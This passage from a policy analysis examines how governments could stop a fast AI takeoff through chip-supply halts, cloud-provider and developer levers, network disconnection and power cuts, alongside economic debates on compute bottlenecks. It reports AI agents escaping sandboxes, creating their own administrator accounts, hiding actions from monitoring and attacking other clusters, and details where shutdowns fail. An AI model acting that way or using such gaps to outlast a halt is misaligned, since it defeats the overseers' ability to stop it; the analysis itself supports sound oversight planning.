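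A state would therefore need to stop new supply soon after it shut down the existing machines, starting with the chips closest to use. Delivered chips waiting for power are weeks or months from running, while a wafer that has just entered the factory is most of a year away. An order against switching on new chips would deal with the most urgent part of the supply and give governments more time to negotiate a production halt with chipmakers.

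## Whether a takeoff can continue on a fixed or shrinking stock of chips

If the supply of new chips stops, developers still have their existing chips, though a partial shutdown would leave them with fewer. Progress will continue and may accelerate if AI systems can keep finding better algorithms on the remaining chips, but it will slow if each advance takes more experiments than the last. Researchers disagree about which is more likely, partly because AI companies publish little of the data needed to settle the question.

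### What AI research uses compute for

AI companies use research compute for experiments, for the final training runs that produce finished models, and for running AI systems that do research themselves. Most of it seems to go to experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, though Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how large that share is.

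A fully automated lab would have to divide its chips between running AI researchers and running their experiments. Extra researchers could make up for scarce experiments by testing ideas on smaller models and stopping unpromising runs early. Skeptics answer that nobody knows whether a machine learning idea works until somebody tries it, so a million AI researchers waiting for the same few experiments may not achieve much more than a thousand would.

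### The elasticity of substitution

Economists describe this trade-off with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

*F* = [*aE*<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − *a*)*W*<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*F* is effective research effort, *E* is compute for experiments and *W* is research labor, whether human or AI, all measured relative to today. The weight *a* is the importance of compute at today's mix of compute and labor. The elasticity σ measures how easily a lab can replace one input with the other. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the price of compute, a lab with an elasticity of 2 will use about 20 percent more compute per researcher, while a lab with an elasticity of 0.5 will use about 5 percent more.

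If the elasticity of substitution between labor and experiments (σ) is above one, the two are substitutes, and enough researchers can produce any amount of progress from a fixed supply of experiments. If σ is below one, they are complements, and a fixed supply of experiments puts a ceiling on research effort that more or smarter researchers cannot raise. If σ is 0.83 and the two inputs have equal weight, the ceiling is 32 times today's effort. If σ is exactly one, there is no ceiling, but doubling the labor always produces less than double the effort.

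A second equation connects research effort to a takeoff:

rate of algorithmic improvement = *θA*<sup>φ</sup>*F*<sup>λ</sup>

*A* is the quality of the algorithms and *θ* is a constant. The exponent φ measures whether past discoveries make the next one easier or harder. The exponent λ is at most one, and it is lower when researchers working at the same time get in each other's way. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu use this equation in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* to work out when progress would explode on fixed compute. If σ is above one, the condition is φ + λ > 1, which they consider possible on the existing evidence. If σ is below one, φ alone has to exceed one. They find that fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

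### Two opposite estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company's wages, headcount and compute in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If companies can easily substitute compute for employees, they should have responded by using much more compute per employee.

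In the first version of the analysis, researchers did substitute for compute, with an estimated elasticity of 2.58, well above one. The second version replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and the estimate fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

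The two versions give different results because the largest models grew so quickly. A unit of compute became cheaper, but the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies meanwhile spent a growing share of their money on compute. The first version uses the price of a unit of compute, so the growing share suggests that companies could substitute compute for labor as it got cheaper. The second uses the price of an experiment, and since companies spent more even as that price rose, it suggests they couldn't do without the experiments.

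Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year implies that experiments used nine times as much compute as final training, although the two figures may count different things. The first estimate also fell to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, when Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated compute prices, although they describe their checks as giving similar results.

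### The dispute between Epoch AI and Forethought

Before Whitfill and Wu published their estimates, researchers at Epoch AI had used a figure from a study of manufacturing that put the elasticity between labor and capital at 0.7. They argued that if AI research were similar, a takeoff driven only by software would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He calculated that an elasticity of about 0.7 would limit progress to six times today's pace, even with unlimited superintelligent researchers, and he found such a low limit hard to believe.

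Davidson also objected that economists estimate these elasticities from cases where the ratio of labor to capital varies about twofold, whereas a takeoff could multiply research labor by many thousands. He added that their data measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Eight AI researchers surveyed by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo gave a median guess that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

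He also questioned whether the supply of experiments is fixed. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. A skeptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments count, and that these still need as much compute as before because the frontier moves too. Davidson answers that over the past ten years the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments fell, but algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is good evidence against the strictest form of the bottleneck and against the second of Whitfill and Wu's estimates. It is weaker evidence against a moderate bottleneck, because the number of researchers rose sharply in the same years and may have made up for the drop in experiments.

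Davidson concludes that σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) assumed a value of 1, which Davidson now thinks is probably a little too high. He says the difference matters little until AI has multiplied research labor about 100,000-fold. But by his own formula, a thousandfold increase in labor would make progress about 10 times faster at σ = 0.83 and about 32 times faster at σ = 1, which is a large difference for a government trying to respond within weeks.

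The ceilings also depend on the weight given to compute, which Davidson set at one half. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), written for Epoch AI, puts compute's share of research spending at about two-thirds. Using that share as the weight would lower the ceiling from 6 to about 3 at an elasticity of 0.7, and from 32 to about 8 at 0.83. Davidson would presumably take these lower ceilings as further evidence that the elasticity must be higher, since he judges which ceilings are plausible by thinking through what abundant AI labor could do and by asking AI researchers. Someone who trusts the economic estimates more than these intuitions could just as reasonably accept the low ceilings.

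Ho and Whitfill's own argument concerns the returns to research, meaning how many times software efficiency doubles when research inputs double once. A software feedback loop accelerates if the returns are above one. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency has grown at a rate of about 1.1 a year (on a logarithmic scale), compute at 1.3 and staff at 0.85. Weighting compute at two-thirds gives

1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96,

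which is close enough to one that the data can't show which side it is on. But this figure describes what happens when labor and compute grow together. If only labor grows, and σ is one, the returns are a third as large, or about 0.32. Ho and Whitfill also made estimates that used the number of published papers to measure research effort, and some of these were comfortably above one. The same correction brings all their central estimates below it.

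They consider both the data and the models too weak to prove that a takeoff would die out, and want AI labs to run experiments, such as randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much they discover. They also point out that simple models put no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. Some discoveries have to come in sequence, and each experiment takes time to run, so even unlimited researchers couldn't make unlimited progress in five minutes. These delays would give a state some extra time whatever the elasticity is.

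Davidson's conclusion is fairly close to theirs. He estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that better software alone will raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year.

### Whether today's feedback loops are strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing an elasticity. They ask how much each improvement in AI raises the productivity of AI research, and how large that effect must be before progress accelerates with no growth in compute or staff. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

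(returns to research) × (research productivity gained per point of AI capability) × (points of capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale for comparing AI models. They set the returns to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They set the last term at 6.5 because models have historically gained about 6.5 points each time training compute grew by a factor of 2.7. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each new point of capability would have to make AI research more than about 15 percent more productive.

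They estimate that the actual figure is 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was still unclear whether AI helped software engineers. In an Anthropic survey published in April 2026, the company's own staff reported working about four times faster with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded. The true figure may be lower, because Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated the benefit and because coding is only part of research.

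If they are right, a takeoff could not yet sustain itself on a fixed stock of chips. Algorithms would keep improving after the supply of new chips stopped, but more and more slowly. The margin is narrow, though. The 9 percent is an average over more than a year in which AI became steadily more useful. If the whole gain had come in the last nine of the 16 points, the recent figure would already be at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to rise and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. Tadepalli's simulations of such a loop can't settle the question, because they leave out shortages of compute for experiments and training.

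There is some direct evidence that AI labor runs into limits. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress leveled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human labor kept producing gains for longer. Other limits may appear once AI has improved the parts of the process it is good at. If two necessary parts of training cost the same, making one of them free only halves the total cost. Progress might then come in a spurt that ends when the part AI hasn't improved accounts for most of the cost, though a spurt could still be dangerous.

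### What a partial shutdown would do

Ten times as much compute makes the intelligence explosion about five times faster, according to a rule of thumb from the AI Futures Project. Davidson reports the rule in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a July 2026 critique of the project's proposal for a US–China deal that would pause software progress while compute kept growing. Davidson warns that if the deal collapsed after compute had grown 100-fold, a takeoff that would have lasted a year might take only two weeks.

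Davidson uses the rule only for increases. If it also holds for cuts, and a fraction *s* of the compute remains, a takeoff becomes slower by a factor of

(1/*s*)<sup>0.7</sup>,

because ten to the power of 0.7 is about five.

| Compute removed | Takeoff slows by a factor of | A three-month takeoff would last |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 5 months |
| 71% | 2.4 | 7 months |
| 90% | 5 | 15 months |
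| 98.5% | 19 | 4.7 years |
| 99.9% | 125 | 31 years |

The second row shows the effect of shutting down all the AI compute that the five big American owners had at the end of 2025. That would cause an economic crisis and, by this rule, give the world four extra months.

The production function supports a rule of this form. In a fully automated lab, both the researchers and the experiments run on chips. If a state cuts the chips available for each to a fraction *s* of the original number, research effort *F* falls to *s* times its old level, whatever the elasticity. The rate of improvement then falls to *s*<sup>λ</sup> times its old rate, which matches the AI Futures Project's rule if λ is about 0.7.

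Nobody has tested the rule in either direction. One reason to expect cuts to behave differently from increases is that developers also use chips to serve customers. A company that used half its chips for customers and half for research could lose half of them without slowing its research, if it was willing to stop serving customers. A state that wanted to slow research would have to prevent the company from moving its remaining chips to research, for example by restricting what those chips could do.

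A sudden cut might also slow a takeoff more than the rule suggests, at least at first. Davidson notes that economists tend to find labor and capital harder to substitute in the short run than in the long run, possibly because companies need time to reorganize production around the inputs they have. A lab that lost most of its chips overnight would be left with broken training runs and plans made for more chips. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI systems might reorganize the work in days or weeks rather than years, so the disruption could end before a government had decided what to do next.

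Cunningham and colleagues cite research which found that many algorithmic improvements work best in very large training runs. In the extreme case, a better algorithm adds nothing until a developer has enough compute to use it. Taking away chips would then make it very hard to train a better successor, although existing models would remain as capable as before. But developers may have found so many large-scale algorithms because they expected ever more compute. A lab with a permanent shortage would have good reason to seek methods that suit small training runs.

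Finally, the rule applies to the compute available to a particular project. If a state shut down 90 percent of the world's chips but missed the cluster where the takeoff was happening, the shutdown would not slow the takeoff.

### A strong lever when it is least needed

The usefulness of a fivefold slowdown depends on the elasticity, even if a proportional cut slows research by the same factor at every elasticity. The elasticity affects how fast progress can be before the cut, and so how fast it can be afterwards. The next table takes Forethought's ceilings, with equal weights for labor and compute, and divides them by five to represent the loss of 90 percent of compute.

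| Elasticity | Maximum pace with all chips | Maximum pace with 10% of chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's | 0.4 times today's |
| 0.71 | 6 times | 1.1 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 6 times |
| 0.91 | 1,000 times | 200 times |
| 1 or above | No ceiling | No ceiling |

A partial shutdown works best when compute is a tight bottleneck, but a state needs it least then because the takeoff would be slower anyway. At an elasticity of 0.71, a 90 percent cut in chips brings even a very large number of superintelligent researchers down to roughly today's pace. Without the cut, they could have reached at most six times today's pace, and ordinary politics might have had time to deal with that. If compute is a loose bottleneck, a takeoff can be extremely fast, and the same cut leaves it fast enough to be dangerous.

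People who fear a takeoff within weeks usually believe that AI labor can get around a shortage of experiments, so they cannot also assume that taking away some of the chips will bring research to a standstill. This weakens the case for emergency control. Skeptics of fast takeoffs can rely on partial cuts, but they have less reason to support them.

Partial cuts are most useful at intermediate elasticities. At an elasticity of 0.83, a partial cut could slow a takeoff that would otherwise be too fast for any government to keep up with, though it would still be very fast. Nobody knows whether the real value is close to 0.83, and a government would be unlikely to find out during an emergency.

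### Why a complete halt is different

A complete halt avoids the problem because its effect doesn't depend on how well labor can replace experiments. With no chips running (*s* = 0), there are no AI researchers, experiments or training runs, so automated research falls to zero for any values of σ and λ.

By the AI Futures Project's rule, going from a 90 percent cut in compute to a 99 percent cut slows a takeoff by only another factor of five. By the same rule, a state would have to remove about 97 percent of the compute to stretch a one-month takeoff to a year, and about 99.9 percent to stretch it to ten years.

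A halt would have to leave no project with enough chips to run a large AI research workforce, but it would not have to reach every gaming computer. Nobody knows exactly how many chips such a workforce would need. Human researchers could also keep thinking about algorithms while the chips were off, and might have untested ideas ready when the chips came back on. Forethought raises a similar worry in its critique of the US–China plan, that a country could make a sudden leap by using algorithms the agreement had banned.

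A partial shutdown could still be a sensible first step if a state is not ready to carry out a full halt. In the earlier example, a six-month warning left a state only 18 days to respond once AI was advancing at ten times today's pace. If the state could immediately shut down 90 percent of the relevant compute and progress slowed fivefold, it would have 90 days to find and stop the rest.

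## Stopping computation through developers, cloud providers and networks

The companies that run AI data centers can stop their own machines without cutting off the electricity. They know which chips are running each job, and their staff already have the access needed to stop it, so a government that wanted a halt would probably call these companies first.

### Five levers

| Lever | Who can use it | Rough execution time |
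|---|---|---|
| Stopping jobs | The developer | Seconds to minutes |
| Revoking credentials | The developer or cloud provider | Minutes, or hours for sessions already open |
| Suspending a cloud account | The cloud provider | Minutes to hours |
| Powering down a hall | Whoever operates the building or the servers | Minutes if abrupt, hours if orderly |
| Disconnecting a site from the internet | The site operator or its network carriers | Minutes remotely, hours by hand |

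These times are estimates for a prepared operator whose control software works. They leave out detection and decision.

Scheduling software assigns chips to jobs, which are programs that may each run on thousands of chips at once, and can also end those jobs. By default, Slurm and Kubernetes, two widely used examples, kill any program still running 30 seconds after a signal to stop. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so ending a training job loses only the work done since the last copy. Clusters often restart failed jobs automatically, so an engineer who kills the programs without canceling the job may find it running again minutes later.

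An automatic shutdown failed at OpenAI on September 20, 2026, after a research model in training contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. A reliable off-switch matters much more once monitoring is fast. The failed shutdown accounted for about 90 percent of the time before this run was stopped, whereas in the Hugging Face incident, detection had taken up nearly all the time before the first run was stopped.

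Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let a person or program use a system. Revoking them blocks new requests but usually doesn't stop programs that are already running. Some credentials also keep working after an administrator decides to revoke them. Amazon's temporary credentials, for example, can remain valid for up to 36 hours unless an administrator adds a rule that blocks them. An intruder may also have created extra credentials, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they created their own administrator account.

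An operator can power down a hall remotely through the small management computer built into most servers, which can switch off the main machine even if its software has stopped responding. Technicians can also open the circuit breakers that feed the racks. These breakers sit between the servers and the backup power, so batteries and generators can't keep the chips running. The main drawback is that every other customer in the hall loses service too. The remote method fails if an attacker controls the management network, and someone then has to go to the building.

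### Renting, owning and colocation

A developer that rents compute controls its own jobs, while the cloud provider controls the servers and the account. OpenAI rents most of its compute, so a state could contact the provider instead if OpenAI refused to act or had lost control of its systems. The provider may not know which job is dangerous, though, because large customers often rent whole servers and manage the software themselves.

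Google owns most of the machines it uses, so there is usually no separate provider to contact. If Google refused to cooperate, a state would have to compel it or cut off its sites from outside.

At a colocation site, a landlord supplies the building, power and cooling, and tenants install their own servers. The landlord can cut a tenant's power and usually its network lines, but it can't log in to the servers, so it can't stop one job and leave the others running. Some sites involve more than two companies. At OpenAI's large site in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe develops the buildings, Oracle installs and runs the servers, and OpenAI uses the compute. An emergency plan has to specify which company acts, because otherwise each may wait for the others.

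Developers also spread their work across providers. Anthropic uses compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so if one of them suspended Anthropic's account, the company would still have the other two.

### What cloud contracts allow

Amazon's standard customer agreement lets it suspend an account as soon as it gives notice if it determines that the customer's activity is a security risk to its services or to anyone else, could expose Amazon to liability, or breaches the agreement. Amazon can also end the contract to comply with the law or a government request. Other large providers have similar terms.

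An AI system attacking other companies would easily meet the security condition, but a software intelligence explosion inside a developer's own research cluster might not if it broke no law and harmed nobody outside. A provider that suspended the account anyway could be sued by a customer that pays it billions of dollars a year. The largest developers negotiate their own contracts, which are mostly confidential and may remove some of the provider's rights to suspend an account.

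These clauses permit a provider to act but don't oblige it to. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so cutting off these developers would reduce both their cloud revenue and the value of their investments. A state that couldn't rely on the providers' voluntary cooperation would need a compulsory order.

### Cases of fast withdrawal

On January 9, 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon told the social network Parler that it would suspend Parler's hosting account the next night because Parler had failed to remove posts encouraging violence. Parler went offline on schedule. It sued, but on January 21 a federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service. Parler returned with a new host about five weeks after going offline.

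Amazon gave Parler little more than a day's notice before it stopped hosting the site, but it had been sending Parler examples of violent posts for weeks. Parler was also a small customer that depended on one host, and anyone could see that its website was down. A frontier developer, however, may already have copies of its model at another provider, and outsiders can't see whether a training run has stopped.

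On July 22, 2025, four days after the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, Microsoft cut off the company's email and other office software. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court on July 28, and Microsoft restored the services by July 30. The case shows that a provider can act quickly against a customer in another country but may back down within days. Nayara lost only its office software, and its refinery kept operating. A developer that lost only its email could likewise keep training models.

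A customer who is warned of a cutoff can move its data elsewhere first. In August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The newspaper later reported that the unit had moved the data within days of the first report, before Microsoft cut off the unit's access to some services on September 25. A model's weights would probably be much easier to move than an archive of phone calls.

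The closest the US government has come to stopping a frontier developer was in June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company received an export control order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disagreed with the order but withdrew both models from all customers to make sure it complied. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the withdrawal at 12:25 a.m., so the withdrawal took at most about seven hours.

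A government can therefore get a developer to withdraw its best models from hundreds of millions of people in one evening. But the order restricted who could use the models and didn't require Anthropic to turn off any chips. Its other models stayed available, and the company could have used the freed computing capacity for research. In a software intelligence explosion, the dangerous work would happen inside the developer, so withdrawing a public service would do little to stop it.

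### Regulating through cloud providers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and co-authors, proposes that governments regulate AI through cloud providers, somewhat as they use banks to fight money laundering. Providers would protect AI systems from theft, keep records of large-scale compute use, verify who their customers are and broadly what they are doing, and deny service to those who break the rules.

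A provider can do much of this without reading a customer's data. It knows how many chips a customer has rented and for how long, so it can estimate the size of a training run:

training compute = chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds

An H100 chip has a peak of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, so 20,000 of them running at 40 percent of that peak perform 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. At that rate, a training run would take about 145 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in the revoked US executive order. A provider can also use patterns of network traffic and power use to help distinguish training from inference, which is the running of a finished model.

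These records would help most before an emergency, because officials would know which providers to call and how many chips were involved. They would be less useful for recognizing a takeoff. Automated research could consist of many small experiments and AI systems doing research, none of which would cross a threshold for a single training run. A customer could also split its work among providers, and no provider would see the total unless they pooled their records. A provider that is also a frontier developer, such as Google, would be reporting on itself.

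Customer identification came closer to becoming US law than any other part of the proposal. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report foreign training runs that could produce models useful for cyberattacks. The rule would also have let the department restrict service to particular foreign customers or countries. It was still only a proposal at the end of 2025. Its reporting requirement was based on the revoked executive order, but its customer identification requirement was also based on a 2021 order that remained in force.

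Even if the department adopted the rule, it would not cover American customers. Cloud providers know who OpenAI and Anthropic are, so this gap matters mainly when an unknown group, or an escaped AI system, rents chips under a false identity or through an American front company.

### The 2026 training pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused large amounts of work in 2026, mostly in reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe the summer pauses. OpenAI's second pause followed the September 20 incident.

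| Company | What it paused | How long | What was outside the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | RL training of its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | Smaller-scale training, other research and customer products |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned RL run | Until August 28 | As above |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and use with tools of its most capable models | 11 days, until October 1 | Less capable models |
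| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk RL environments (sets of practice tasks) for unreleased models | Several weeks, longer for some | Lower-risk RL environments |

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also stopped its frontier models from working in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It reviewed these workloads one at a time before letting them resume. On August 18, many jobs involving Astra, its next major model, were still on hold.

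The pauses are good evidence that a developer can stop large training workloads and restart them later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted the big RL run once new security requirements were in place and began releasing Astra within days. OpenAI also reported that stopping was very costly and delayed its research.

But the companies chose what to stop and when, and much of their work continued. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and product work during the summer pause. Neither company said it had turned chips off, and a developer can move idle chips to another project within minutes. A state facing a takeoff would have to stop the smaller experiments too, because automated researchers could use them to find better algorithms.

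Outsiders also had to rely on the companies' own statements about what had stopped. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and another safety organization, Redwood Research, found a flaw that agents at OpenAI could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organizations have not verified this.

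Anthropic announced a different kind of pause on November 30. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company had moved the start of its next model's initial training from November to January and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to build its successors. The wait directly slows the loop behind a software intelligence explosion without turning off any machines. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days, and UNN attributes the shorter wait to competition. Two weeks also gives little protection if a model can make large improvements afterward.

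### Why computation continues without the internet

Cutting a data center off from the internet does not stop its chips. A training run reads its data from storage inside the building, and the chips exchange results over an internal network. AI systems doing research on the same cluster can write code, launch experiments and read the results without any outside connection. They may miss new papers and software, but a developer can keep local copies of existing ones.

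AI training does not need internet access. For security, Anthropic has set its clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, and OpenAI barred internet access when it resumed frontier training on October 1.

Disconnection can still be useful, because it keeps a dangerous system from attacking other computers, sending its weights elsewhere or serving users. It also interrupts a training run spread across several sites, if the operator cuts the private lines between them as well as the public internet. A capable system may be able to get out through a single missed line. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that agents in its security tests escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, using previously unknown software flaws.

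The order of the steps also matters. If staff manage a site remotely and cut its only connection before stopping its jobs, they may have to drive there to stop them. A separate management line avoids this problem if the AI system can't reach it. Disconnection also makes a halt harder to confirm, because a disconnected cluster may still be running at full power. The site's electricity meter would show whether it is.

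## Cutting electricity to data centers

If nobody inside a data center is willing or able to stop the computation, a state could try to cut the electricity from outside. A utility can usually disconnect a large site within minutes by opening circuit breakers at the substation that feeds it, without entering the building or knowing what the chips are doing. But most data centers have backup batteries and generators, which may keep the chips running for hours or days after the grid connection is cut.

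### How long backup power lasts

When grid power fails, batteries run the servers while the generators start, which usually takes less than a minute. The generators, most of which burn diesel, then power the servers and the cooling until the fuel runs out.

A commenter on Slashdot's *US Grid Operator PJM Proposes Forcing Data Center Off Grid During Emergencies*, who seems to know the industry, says backup batteries last four to five minutes and generator fuel lasts 24 to 48 hours for most providers. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site, and the 2005 edition of the TIA-942 standard called for 72 or 96 hours at its two highest levels.

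| Power source | How long it can run the whole site |
|---|---|
| Batteries | About 5 to 15 minutes |
| Generators, with fuel stored on site | About 12 to 96 hours |
| Generators, with fuel deliveries | As long as the deliveries continue |

A large diesel generator burns roughly 70 gallons per megawatt-hour. A 100-megawatt site running on diesel would need about 168,000 gallons a day, or 21 tanker trucks carrying 8,000 gallons each. A one-gigawatt site would need a truck about every seven minutes. Police could stop deliveries on that scale by closing a few roads, and the operator of a very large site might struggle to arrange them even without a blockade.

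The operator can make the stored fuel last longer by switching off some of the chips:

running time = hours of fuel at full load / share of the load still running

A site with enough fuel for 48 hours at full load could run a tenth of that load for 20 days, or a hundredth for more than six months. The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb is that research on a tenth of the compute goes about a fifth as fast. Twenty days at that speed would produce as much progress as four days at full power, twice what the same fuel would produce with every chip on. An AI agent could keep a few copies of itself running on even less power.

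Backup systems can also fail early. The OECD's *AI-Induced Power Fluctuations Damage Data Center Infrastructure* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, describes batteries, generators and cooling units that malfunction or wear out early because AI workloads draw power unevenly. A state couldn't count on such failures, but some sites would probably shut down before their fuel ran out.

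Some sites have no generators. According to the same Slashdot commenter, some new inference data centers have only enough battery power to shut down their servers in an orderly way, because other sites can take over their work. Microsoft said in November 2025 that the AI chips at its large new Atlanta site would have no backup generators or batteries, because the local grid was reliable enough. A utility could stop the chips at such a site almost immediately. Training jobs can restart from saved copies, so other developers may also decide that full backup power isn't worth the cost.

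Any backup power at a site adds directly to the response time. If AI is advancing at ten times today's pace, 48 hours on generators allows as much progress as 20 days at today's pace. An AI system could also use that time to escape. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took over several clusters in under 13 hours. A state would therefore need to cut a site's power and network connections at the same time.

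If officers can get into the building, they can shut off the servers without the utility's help by opening the breakers between the servers and the backup power. Cutting the grid connection is mainly useful when the operator refuses to cooperate and the state can't or won't force its way in.

### When the data center has its own power plant

On-site generation means power plants at a data center that supply it in normal operation, with or without a grid connection. A data center with enough on-site generation can keep running after the utility disconnects it. To shut it down, a state then has to either order the operator to stop the plant or cut off the plant's fuel.

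Most of these plants burn natural gas, which usually arrives by pipeline. A site with large diesel tanks can run for days without a delivery, but a gas plant with no other fuel stops soon after somebody closes the valve. The gas supplier could therefore cut the site's power, as the utility can at an ordinary site. If the site also has a grid connection or diesel generators, a state might have to cut several supplies at once. A nuclear reactor would be much harder to stop by cutting off fuel, since it typically runs for a year and a half or more between refuelings.

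On-site generation is becoming more common because developers don't want to wait for grid connections. xAI installed gas turbines at its Memphis data center in 2024 for this reason. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* reports that Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in gas turbines to get new sites running. It also cites an estimate by the insurance broker Howden that up to 58 percent of power demand would have to come from alternative sources if data centers kept expanding at the current rate without drawing more power from the grid. That assumption is extreme, so the actual share of new projects with their own power plants may be much lower.

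State policy is also moving toward data centers that supply their own electricity. According to Heatmap's *bring your own generation comes with its own risks*, Michigan, Oregon, Florida, Washington, Georgia, Illinois and Delaware are at various stages of passing laws to this effect. Energy Central reports that the governors of Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Maryland and Virginia have proposed a similar arrangement, with faster approval for such projects in return. It also describes a New Hampshire law that exempts off-grid electricity providers from state utility regulation.

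These policies aim to protect households from higher bills and spare the grid, but they also make it harder for a state to cut a data center's power, which it might want to do in an emergency. Legislators could avoid this by requiring each new power plant to have a shutdown control that public officials can use, but regulators haven't yet settled more basic questions. MacCarthy and Klaus, in *What the New Congress Needs to Do Now on AI Data Centers*, write that policymakers still have to work out how to regulate sites that generate their own power but stay connected to the grid.

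### The Northern Virginia events

Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centers, and on two occasions many of them disconnected from the grid within seconds. Nobody ordered the disconnections, but they show what happens to computation when a region's data centers lose grid power at the same time.

On July 10, 2024, equipment failed on a high-voltage transmission line. The line's automatic controls repeatedly tried to restore service, which caused six brief voltage drops in less than 90 seconds. Many data centers had protection systems that counted these drops and, after about three in one minute, switched the site to backup power until somebody reconnected it by hand. Around 60 data centers disconnected from the grid, reducing demand by about 1.5 gigawatts.

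Data centers dropped off the grid again on July 22, 2026, on a larger scale. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) puts the loss at 3 gigawatts within seconds, and *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* (Owens, 2026) puts it at more than 3 gigawatts. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) puts it at 3.8 gigawatts and reports that it was the largest such event in the history of PJM, the company that runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States.

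These data centers disconnected from the grid, but their servers kept running on backup power, so the frequent news descriptions of them as having "tripped offline" are misleading. If a state had deliberately cut off the same sites, it would have removed 3.8 gigawatts of demand from the grid in seconds but, at least at first, stopped very little computation.

The events also show that a meter at the grid connection can't confirm a shutdown, because it reads zero as soon as the site switches to backup power, even though the chips are still running. Inspectors would need meters closer to the servers, or they could look for generator exhaust and heat from the cooling system.

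Both events were short, and the operators could return to the grid when they chose. A fire at a substation in Loudoun County, also in Northern Virginia, was a better test of a long cutoff. Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES* cites a report by the state's environment department that the data centers served by the substation used backup power for several days in late June and early July 2025. They may well have needed fuel deliveries to last that long. A state could block such deliveries in a deliberate cutoff, but it would have to plan for that separately.

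### The risk to the grid

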